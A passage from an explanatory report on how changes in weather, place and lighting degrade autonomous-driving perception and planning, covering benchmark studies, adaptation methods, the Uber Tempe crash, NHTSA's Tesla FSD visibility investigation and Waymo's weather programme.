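| Imitation learner | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Reinforcement learner | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The new town reduced performance far more than the new weather did. It cut the success rates of the first two drivers by more than half, even though trips there were shorter (360 metres on average, against 770 in the training town) and so gave the car fewer chances to fail. The imitation learner hit a fixed object every 5.4 km under training conditions, every 4.1 km in new weather and every 0.4 km in the new town. The reinforcement learner did so badly under training conditions that its results provide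 little evidence about domain shift.

This doesn't mean that place matters more than weather in general, because, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, the driving systems had trained in four kinds of weather but only one town. The new weather was also mild and similar to the training weather, with no fog, snow or darkness.

The modular pipeline did better when both town and weather were new than when only the town was. Chance may explain part of this, because each combination of town and weather set had only 25 trips, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The pipeline's perception also happened to work better in the test weather than in the training weather. But on the simplest task, driving straight along an empty street, its success rate fell from 92% in the new town to 50% when the weather was new too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute that drop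 to perception, which failed systematically in complex weather in a new place. When the pipeline could not find the road, its driving rules had no usable input, so it tended either to drive well or to fail completely.

Researchers still use CARLA, which now has more places to test. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses six of its towns. Sun and colleagues used CARLA to render their SHIFT dataset.

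### Detectors trained only on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 daytime images taken in clear weather from BDD100K, a large American collection of driving videos. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on 3,134 images from *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a Swiss collection of driving scenes in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

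Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, which finds all objects in a single pass over the image. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of the image to every other part.

The detectors had to find cars, buses, trucks and people. A predicted box counted as correct if it had the right label and if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. From these results the researchers calculated mAP50, a form of average precision that gives the four classes equal weight. The loss in each condition is

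loss = (clear score − bad-weather score) / clear score,

or zero if the detector improved. The last column gives the Weather Robustness Index, which is the average score across the four bad conditions divided by the clear score.

| Detector | Clear score | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% | 0.80 |
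| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% | 0.73 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% | 0.69 |

Night was the worst condition for every detector, and fog did almost no harm. Faster R-CNN ranks first on the index because it lost the smallest share of its score. But its average score in bad conditions was 45.0, compared with 50.9 for YOLO11m, so a carmaker who chose by the index would get the detector that performs worse in those conditions. DETR ranks last, but its score was so low in clear weather that poor training may be as much to blame as its design.

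The large losses at night come mostly from buses and trucks. YOLO11m lost 22% of its score on cars and 35% on people, but 78% on buses and 91% on trucks. The night images contain only 22 trucks, and each YOLO version found five of them, yet trucks count as much in the overall score as the 2,000 cars. For cars and people alone, the five detectors lost between 27% and 39% of their scores at night. These losses are still serious. At the setting Mahin and colleagues used to count missed objects, YOLO11m found 55% of people in the clear images and 36% in the night ones.

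Mahin and colleagues also measured how well each detector's confidence matched its accuracy. They grouped detections by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of detections in group m and N is the total. If a detector is 90% confident in a group of boxes but right about only 60% of them, that group's error is 0.3. The YOLO detectors' overall error stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. DETR's rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, so a planner could not use its confidence to decide when to slow down.

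### How much of the loss comes from the weather

The clear and bad-weather images differed in camera and country as well as weather. The fog result suggests that these other differences affected the scores. Faster R-CNN's average score was about 7% higher in fog than in clear weather, a gain that the loss formula counts as zero loss. Fog is unlikely to make objects easier to detect, so the Swiss scenes were probably easier in some other way.

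One likely reason is that the ACDC scenes were less crowded. The clear test images contain about 11 cars each, while those from ACDC contain between four and five. Crowded scenes have more distant and half-hidden cars, which are hard to detect in any weather. If the ACDC scenes were easier, the table understates the effect of the weather. But a detector trained on American buses and trucks may be worse at detecting Swiss ones, in which case the table overstates the effect for those classes.

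Comparisons between the bad conditions are safer because the images come from the same collection. The detectors' losses were at least 50 percentage points larger at night than in fog, which is good evidence that darkness was much harder for them. The comparison is still imperfect because Sakaridis and colleagues put the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night.

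Both collections allow better comparisons. ACDC pairs every bad-weather image with a clear daytime image from nearly the same spot, so testing the detectors on the clear images would have removed most of the difference in place. About 40% of BDD100K's object-detection images show night scenes, according to Sakaridis and colleagues, so Mahin and colleagues could also have tested the detectors on American streets at night. Because they made neither comparison, their percentages measure the combined effect of changes in weather, place and camera.

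### Changing one factor, then several

A detector may miss a distant truck that has no effect on the car's path, so a lower detection score does not measure how much worse the car will drive. Mallak and Maalouf tested driving rather than detection, using their five factors (scene, season, weather, time of day and other agents). Their simulator, VISTA, starts from recorded drives and redraws the view when the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. A network's steering errors therefore affect the situations it faces next, as they did for ALVINN.

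The table gives the average fall in success from each network's result under its own training conditions.

| What changed | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 28.6% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, and cars to animals | 22.3% |
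| Autumn to summer, and day to night | 68.8% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81.0% |

Moving to town and changing to night together reduced success by 28.6%, slightly less than either change alone. If each change left 69% of the original success and the two acted independently, together they would leave 0.69 × 0.69 = 48%, a loss of 52%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides.

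Differences between the recordings are another possible explanation. VISTA builds its scenes from real drives, so the roads and bends probably differ between sets of conditions. One network trained only on rural roads on dry summer days succeeded in 60.6% of urban runs on a dry day, 80.7% in rain and 84.8% at night. Rain and darkness are unlikely to make city driving easier, so the dry daytime recordings may have contained harder streets.

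The large seasonal losses need similar caution. The starting season is the one the network trained in, so each row may describe a different network. The loss was 84.6% from autumn to spring, compared with 15.2% from summer to spring, but Mallak and Maalouf describe an autumn network trained on a single recorded drive. The small amount of training data may explain the larger loss as well as the change of season does.

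The number of changed factors is a poor predictor of difficulty. A vision transformer without pretraining succeeded in every run under its training conditions, but in only 63% with one factor changed, 56% with two and 49% with three. The first change lowered the success rate by 37 percentage points, and the next two lowered it by 7 each. Some of the larger pretrained networks did slightly better with three changes than with two, because the set of test conditions also changed. Each run lasted 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or less than seven seconds of driving.

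### The same street with a different appearance

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, tried to change a scene's appearance without changing the positions of roads and vehicles, so that the same path would still be correct. Their benchmark, navdream, starts with 2,304 real scenes from NAVSIM, a collection for testing planners. An image generator repainted each scene in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, sunset, dust, motion blur and the look of a computer game.

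The researchers tested three end-to-end planners, which convert camera images directly into a path for the next four seconds. LTF calculates one path, DiffusionDrive starts from rough paths and refines them step by step, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of possible paths and picks the best. The overall score, EPDMS, is calculated for each scene as

EPDMS = (product of the penalty terms) × (weighted average of the other terms).

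The penalty terms cover collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. The other terms include progress, lane keeping and comfort. On five of the repainted styles, LTF's average score fell from 84.5 to 76.0, DiffusionDrive's from 87.3 to 80.4, and GTRS-Dense's from 87.9 to 82.9.

The planners failed in different ways. Multiplying LTF's average penalty terms gives a fall of about 10%, which accounts for its whole loss, so it mainly left the drivable area and collided more often. The same rough calculation for GTRS-Dense gives a fall of only about 3.4%, out of a total loss of 5.7%. Much of the rest came from slower progress and a rougher ride, and in one repainted scene the planner chose a path that barely moved the car.

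Slower progress in bad weather may not always be a mistake. *Drive&Gen* (2025), which uses generated video to test planners, states the assumption behind such tests, that good driving depends largely on the layout of the road and traffic and hardly at all on lighting or weather. This is mostly true of steering but less true of speed, because a careful driver slows down in heavy snow. A planner scored against clear-weather driving can therefore lose marks for being sensibly cautious in a snowstorm.

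The instructions to the image generator specified snow on the ground, which can cover lane markings, so some of the repainted images may lack information that the originals contained. The benchmark is also limited because it has no night style and tests only cameras. It scores each planned path without letting the car follow it, so errors cannot build up.

Planners have improved since those in navdream came out. *DriveTTO* (2026) lists a score of 88.1 for DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM's ordinary test and up to 93.8 for newer systems. These figures use an earlier version of the score. The test does not isolate changes in appearance, so the higher scores do not show whether newer planners are less sensitive to them.

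### More varied training data

The simplest remedy is to train in more of the conditions a car will meet. Mallak and Maalouf report that going from five to 14 recorded drives raised average success in new conditions by 11.8 percentage points, but the five drives were recorded in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets were recorded in summer, the extra drives raised success by 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. The season mattered more, since switching from five spring drives to five summer drives raised success by 7 points, from 45.4% to 52.4%.

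Adding drives in other conditions to the training data helped in conditions that the original data did not cover. When the researchers added rural night drives to the rural daytime data, one pretrained network's success rate in town on a dry day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, while its success rate under the original training conditions fell by only 1.7 points. Also adding urban daytime drives raised its success rate in town in the rain from 78.7% to 93.1%, but lowered it on snowy rural roads from 99.4% to 94.1%.

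Wang and colleagues tested domain randomisation, training on deliberately varied images so that the model relies less on any one appearance. They added five repainted styles to the training data and tested the planners on the other five. This reduced the losses on the unseen styles but did not eliminate them. LTF's loss fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, DiffusionDrive's from 7.9% to 5.3%, and GTRS-Dense's from 5.8% to 3.1%.

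Real bad-weather images take a long time to label. Sakaridis and colleagues report that labeling every pixel in one ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average, so the 1,600 training images alone took about 5,300 hours.

### Synthetic weather

Engineers can add synthetic rain or darkness to a clear image and reuse its labels instead of labelling a new image. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, replayed drives in the CARLA simulator to produce matching clear and bad-weather images. They trained a network on these pairs, and on related images from a generator, to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to clear photographs.

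They then trained a model to label the pixels of street scenes and tested it on ACDC. The score, mean intersection over union, measures how well the predicted area of each class overlaps the true area. They also trained all four versions in the table on clear ACDC images, so the camera and country stayed the same.

| Additional training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
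| None | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Simple edits (blur, colour shifts and similar) | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Simple edits and synthetic weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real bad weather | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

Shapiro and colleagues emphasise that their method closed about 42% of the gap between training without bad weather and training with real examples of it. But nearly all of its advantage over simple edits came from clear images, and in rain and at night the simple edits alone did marginally better. The elaborate synthetic weather added almost nothing in the four conditions it was meant for, while real images clearly improved results in all of them.

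### Aligning features across conditions

A network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to choose an answer. If night images produce different features from daytime images, the final step may give wrong answers. In adversarial alignment, engineers train a second network, the discriminator, to identify which domain the features came from. They train the first network to produce features that the discriminator misclassifies, which makes features from the two domains harder to tell apart. This requires images from the new conditions, but those images don't need labels.

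Matching the overall distributions of day and night features does not ensure that cars match cars and people match people. Suppose 90% of objects in the daytime images are cars, but only 70% at night. If the day and night features match perfectly, an accurate daytime classifier will also label 90% of the night objects as cars, so at least 20% of its night labels will be wrong.

Adversarial alignment can make a model perform worse. On ACDC, a model trained on clear-weather streets scored 38.0 without adaptation. Sakaridis and colleagues found that two adversarial alignment methods lowered this to 33.4 and 32.7, while a third raised it to 39.0. A simpler method, which transferred the broad colour and brightness patterns of the bad-weather images to the clear training images, reached 45.7.

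In *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026) got better results on an easier task, classifying the weather in street photographs. They gave the discriminator the network's current weather prediction as well as its features, to align fog with fog and rain with rain. Average accuracy across five weather types rose from 58.3% to 83.0% for one network and from 68.4% to 85.2% for another.

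Accuracy in clear weather fell by about 14 percentage points for two of the four networks, although Maghsoumi and colleagues say that the method preserves it. They used labelled street images to decide when to stop training. A team without labels for the new conditions could not do that, so its gains might be smaller.

### Adapting while driving

In test-time adaptation, a model keeps adjusting during use, as Stanley's colour model did. One common method updates the statistics that a network uses to rescale its internal values. If a value x had mean μ and standard deviation σ in training, the network rescales it to (x − μ)/σ. If a value averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 20 in daytime training images but averages 40 at night, the rescaled value will average −3 at night unless the network calculates a new mean from recent images. This correction can introduce errors, however, because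 the averages also depend on what is in the images, such as whether the road is empty or busy.

Another method adjusts the network so that its answers become more confident. It minimises the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability the network gives to answer k. This works if the network's most likely answer is usually right. If it is wrong, the adjustment strengthens the mistake. DETR's poor match between confidence and accuracy at night illustrates the danger. Stanley avoided this problem because its lidars supplied labels that did not depend on the camera.

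Adaptation also makes testing harder, because the model driving through a snowstorm is no longer exactly the one the engineers tested. *DriveTTO* leaves the model unchanged and uses extra computing time to search for a better path than the one a fixed planner proposed. But the search depends on a reliable way to rank paths, and Wang and colleagues found that GTRS-Dense often gave high scores to unsafe paths when the appearance of a scene changed.

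### Large pretrained vision models

The largest gains came from networks that other teams had trained on huge collections of internet images. Wang and colleagues replaced the image-processing part of each planner with one such network, DINOv3, and froze its weights, so training on driving data changed only the later parts of the planner. On the repainted scenes, LTF then lost 1.0% of its score instead of 10.1%, and the other two planners lost 0.7% each. None of the three had trained on repainted images.

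DINOv3 is also much larger than the networks it replaced, but a further test makes it less likely that size explains the improvement. With a smaller version of DINOv3, LTF lost 2.2% when the weights stayed frozen and 7.5% when training on driving data changed them, although LTF scored 86.4 on the original scenes in both cases. Training on driving data had apparently made the network rely on details that held only in ordinary conditions, as ALVINN had relied on grass beside the road.

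Mallak and Maalouf also found that pretrained features improved driving in new conditions. Their vision transformer succeeded in 57.2% of runs in those conditions when it trained on driving data alone. With frozen features from a pretrained network (DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2), the success rate was between 84.0% and 88.5%. BLIP-2 had the highest rate but took about 2.4 seconds to process an image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. DINO took about 40 milliseconds, and its success rate was only 4.5 percentage points lower.

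Pretrained networks still need varied training data. Internet images include plenty of rain, snow and sunsets, so conditions that were new to the driving software were probably familiar to the frozen network. Car sensor faults, such as mud on half of a lens, are probably rarer in these images.

The gains were also much smaller when the layout of the scene was difficult. On NAVSIM's harder test, which includes simulated departures from the recorded path, DINOv3 raised LTF's score from 25.2 to 30.4 and GTRS-Dense's from 45.4 to 46.7. Domain randomisation did about as well, with scores of 30.2 and 46.8.

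## Two investigated cases: Uber's crash in Tempe and Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

The controlled experiments tested one model at a time, and nobody was in danger when it failed. On public roads, the outcome also depends on the rest of the vehicle, the person supervising it and the company that deployed it. US agencies have investigated two such cases. In the first, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian on a dry, street-lit road, although its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The second concerns Tesla's camera-based driver assistance in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

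### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental automated driving system was approaching in the right-hand lane at 44 mph. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, uses the car's records to reconstruct what followed. The car had a lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras, with no reported faults.

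| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along that lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
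| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally had the goal of following that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. As soon as it had enough new positions to estimate her motion, the class changed again and the software discarded them.

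Her movement was easy to predict. The positions and lane widths in the NTSB report imply that she covered about 3 metres in the first 1.7 seconds, or roughly 1.75 metres a second. At that speed she would need another 2.4 seconds to cross the left-hand lane and would enter the Volvo's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is exactly when the car's records first place her there. Nearly four seconds before the crash, a straight line through her earlier positions would therefore have predicted her path correctly, however the software classified her.

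A design assumption made the problem worse. Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman the car hit as one.

### When the car could still have braked

Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could manage about 9 on that road, and did not let deceleration increase by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, stopping from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres, so the car would have had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before the impact to stop in time. At that point the software predicted that a cyclist would ride along the next lane.

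Uber's software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber's design treated this as an emergency and imposed a one-second delay, called action suppression, while the software checked the hazard and the human driver was supposed to take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had added the delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently.

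When the second was up, the car still could not avoid a collision within the limits. The design did not allow hard braking just to lessen an impact, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay alone would have changed little, though the delay has attracted much of the criticism. The Volvo was about 22 metres away when the delay began. If it had started braking then, with force building up at the slow rate the system permitted, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later allowed braking force to build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. The lost tracking history did more harm, because the car lost the seconds in which ordinary braking would have been enough.

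The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the collision. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes weren't designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a moving dummy.

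### The safety driver and the company

The woman in the driver's seat was the last protection, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the console where the phone lay. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before, and braked 0.7 seconds after. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a person with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The NTSB concludes that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

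The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB also cites Herzberg's crossing, possibly affected by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

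Uber had made complacency more likely. In autumn 2017 it removed the second employee from each car, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Other developers, including Cruise, put two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019). A camera in each Uber car recorded the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

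### How far Tempe was a case of domain shift

Uber's fatal test drive took place in much the same conditions as its earlier ones. The company's limits for Tempe allowed driving at night and at up to 45 mph, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Drivers told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained drivers for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but its software design did not account for it.

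The crash is therefore mainly a case of a wrong design assumption and poor handling of uncertainty. Domain shift may explain the unstable classification, because a person walking beside a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and such scenes may have been rare in the data used to train Uber's classifier. But the NTSB's explanation does not depend on a gap in the training data, and the software could have predicted her path without classifying her correctly.

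Darkness did affect the cameras. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward cameras' recordings only about two seconds before impact, whereas radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before. Radar and lidar made up for the cameras' weakness at night, but the prediction software did not make use of the extra time.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual road users, because it replayed a known failure, as did the recordings on which Ford's team had eliminated false kerbs in 2007.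 Uber also reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### The Tesla investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must supervise it throughout. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras no longer give a usable picture.

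The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating FSD after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian and another reportedly caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The Verge (2024) reports that the fatal crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. That crash involved a 2021 Model Y, and the other three involved Model 3s, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

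| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 5 November 2024 | It sends Tesla its first questions, with answers due on 18 December |
| 18 March 2026 | It upgrades the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, with nine crashes on its list |
| 2 July 2026 | It sends 24 more requests, with answers due on 12 August |

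The investigation narrowed over time. In 2024 NHTSA suspected that FSD did not react appropriately to poor visibility. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) also raised the possibility that drivers did not know they were responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use the system. By 2026 NHTSA suspected that FSD failed to detect when its cameras were degraded and to warn the driver properly. Driver assistance that performs badly in fog can still be safe if it detects the problem and the driver has time to take over.

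The defect is still an allegation. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA "found" that the system fails to warn drivers, but NHTSA wrote that the available data "raise concerns" about this. An engineering analysis often comes before a recall, but NHTSA can also close the analysis without taking action.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

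Tesla's account comes mostly from NHTSA's summaries. The company started developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

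Tesla has been more confident in public. On an earnings call in April 2025, it claimed that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. When someone wrote that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA quotes Musk's post among 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each one matches what the system can do.

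The nine crashes help show how FSD fails in poor visibility, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate would require the distance FSD has driven in fog, glare and dust, and NHTSA asked for mileage broken down only by driving mode and vehicle model.

### Warnings and false alarms

A degradation detector must balance missed warnings against false ones. Suppose the cameras are badly degraded in 1% of driving minutes. If a detector catches 90% of those minutes but also gives a false alarm in 2% of the others, 69% of its alerts would be false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real degradation.

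According to NHTSA's July letter, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The agency asks why, and whether Tesla tested how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they must step in. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of the detector. These numbers matter for domain shift because a detector trained on few examples of dust may miss it for the same reason the driving software does. General methods for detecting unfamiliar input have the same weakness.

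### What glare, fog and dust do to a camera image

NHTSA distinguishes visibility problems that a car can correct from those it cannot. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights can deal with darkness, and adjusting the camera's exposure can deal with some bright lights. Thick fog, dust and strong glare can still reduce visibility despite these measures.

Fog consists of tiny droplets that scatter light. Some of the light from an object never reaches the camera, while the fog in between scatters daylight into the lens. If an object has brightness L₀ and the fog has brightness L_fog, the camera at distance d records

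L = L₀ e^(−βd) + L_fog (1 − e^(−βd)),

where β is the rate at which the fog scatters light. Take β = 0.03 per metre, which is fog in which a person can just make out a dark object at 100 metres. A dark car with a brightness of 20 stands 50 metres away against a background of 100 at the same distance, and the fog has a brightness of 150. The camera records about 121 for the car and 139 for the background. The difference has shrunk from 80 to 18, and at 100 metres it would be only 4.

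Software can stretch the remaining contrast, but this also amplifies the camera's noise. Once the contrast is smaller than the noise, the car ahead can't be distinguished in the image. The planner then needs a separate signal that the view is poor, or it will treat the missing detection as a clear lane.

A lower speed is another remedy. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car must stay below about 40 mph to stop for an obstacle that becomes detectable only 50 metres ahead.

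In glare, by contrast, pixels facing the sun reach their maximum value and lose all detail, because the sun is several hundred thousand times brighter than sunlit asphalt. If the camera shortens its exposure to prevent this, shaded objects are lost in sensor noise. Light also scatters off dirt on the windscreen and bounces between the lens elements, which adds a bright haze to parts of the image that do not face the sun. If "photon counting" means using the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover detail from pixels that had already reached their maximum.

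Airborne dust scatters light like fog but absorbs more of it. It often comes in sudden plumes, such as those behind a vehicle on a dirt road. A car at 65 mph reaches a plume 60 metres ahead in about two seconds, which leaves little time to detect the problem, warn the driver and hand over control. Dust can also settle on the lens and stay there after the plume has passed.

### Whether radar or lidar would help

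Radar should help most in fog and dust, because its long waves pass through both, and through rain, with little loss. Sunlight does not affect it. It also measures the speed of a vehicle ahead directly, and FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead in the additional crashes NHTSA describes.

But radar gives a coarse picture. It reflects strongly from metal signs and bridges, and software that ignores stationary reflections to avoid false braking may also ignore a stopped car. It reflects weakly from pedestrians, so it is less certain that radar would have helped the pedestrian in Rimrock. Radar data can also be difficult to use, as Sandstorm's builders found with the radar they had fitted for dust.

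Lidar would help more with glare than with fog. The sun disturbs lidar mainly when it shines straight into the sensor, but fog weakens the beam on the way out and on the way back. In the fog in the example above, 22% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches a camera directly, while a lidar beam keeps only 5% of its light over the trip to the object and back. Fog and dust close to the sensor can also produce false obstacles, as raindrops and snowflakes do.

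Supporters of camera-only sensing point out that people drive with their eyes, that only cameras can read signs and traffic lights, and that extra sensors add cost and can conflict with the cameras. The comparison with people is weaker in poor visibility, because people also crash in fog and a careful driver slows down or stops. The Tempe crash gives some support to the concern about conflicting sensors, because radar and lidar classified Herzberg differently within half a second. But both detected something on the road, and the harm came because the system discarded her tracking history when her classification changed. A planner can slow down for an object that several sensors detect, even if they classify it differently.

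Critics sometimes overstate their case too. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls Tesla's system "essentially blind" in these conditions, whereas NHTSA writes that its performance degrades significantly. NHTSA considers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras, but the agency's letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone proves little. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report, says second-hand that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras and that Musk overruled them. It adds, also second-hand, that he later conceded in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no available radar was good enough.

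Physics gives good reason to add radar for detecting vehicles ahead in fog and dust, but we can't tell from physics alone how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented. Tesla is unusually well placed to measure the difference radar makes, because it has run driver assistance both with and without it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests in poor visibility from before and after the change, and for any comparisons between versions.

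## Waymo's robotaxis in 2025 and 2026: floods, a power cut and closed roads

Tesla's driver assistance relies on a person to take over when the cameras fail. Waymo's robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, but they carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. A fleet that busy soon runs into conditions that a single test car might not encounter for years.

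### What Waymo said its cars could handle

Waymo said in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) that its cars drove successfully in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. It was still preparing them for snow.

Waymo's first step is to study the condition. It treats snow as a range of conditions in the air, on the road and along the roadside, much as the Canadian researchers recorded falling snow and road cover separately. By then Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The second step is to build one system for all cities instead of a special version for each. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and changes the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Heating and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear.

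Third, Waymo tests the result on public roads, on closed courses where the cars lose traction on ice, and in simulation. Finally, it opens the service with rules about which local conditions the cars may drive in.

This is a sensible programme, but the announcement gives no failure rates for any kind of weather. The tens of thousands of miles driven in snow were also equivalent to less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million driverless miles the company had completed by then.

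Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026. In late November it was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The fourth step makes this possible, because a company can open in a snowy city before its cars are ready for snow if it keeps them off the road when snow falls.

The 2025 list included rain but not the standing water that heavy rain leaves on roads.

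### The car that slowed down and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down but still drove in, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

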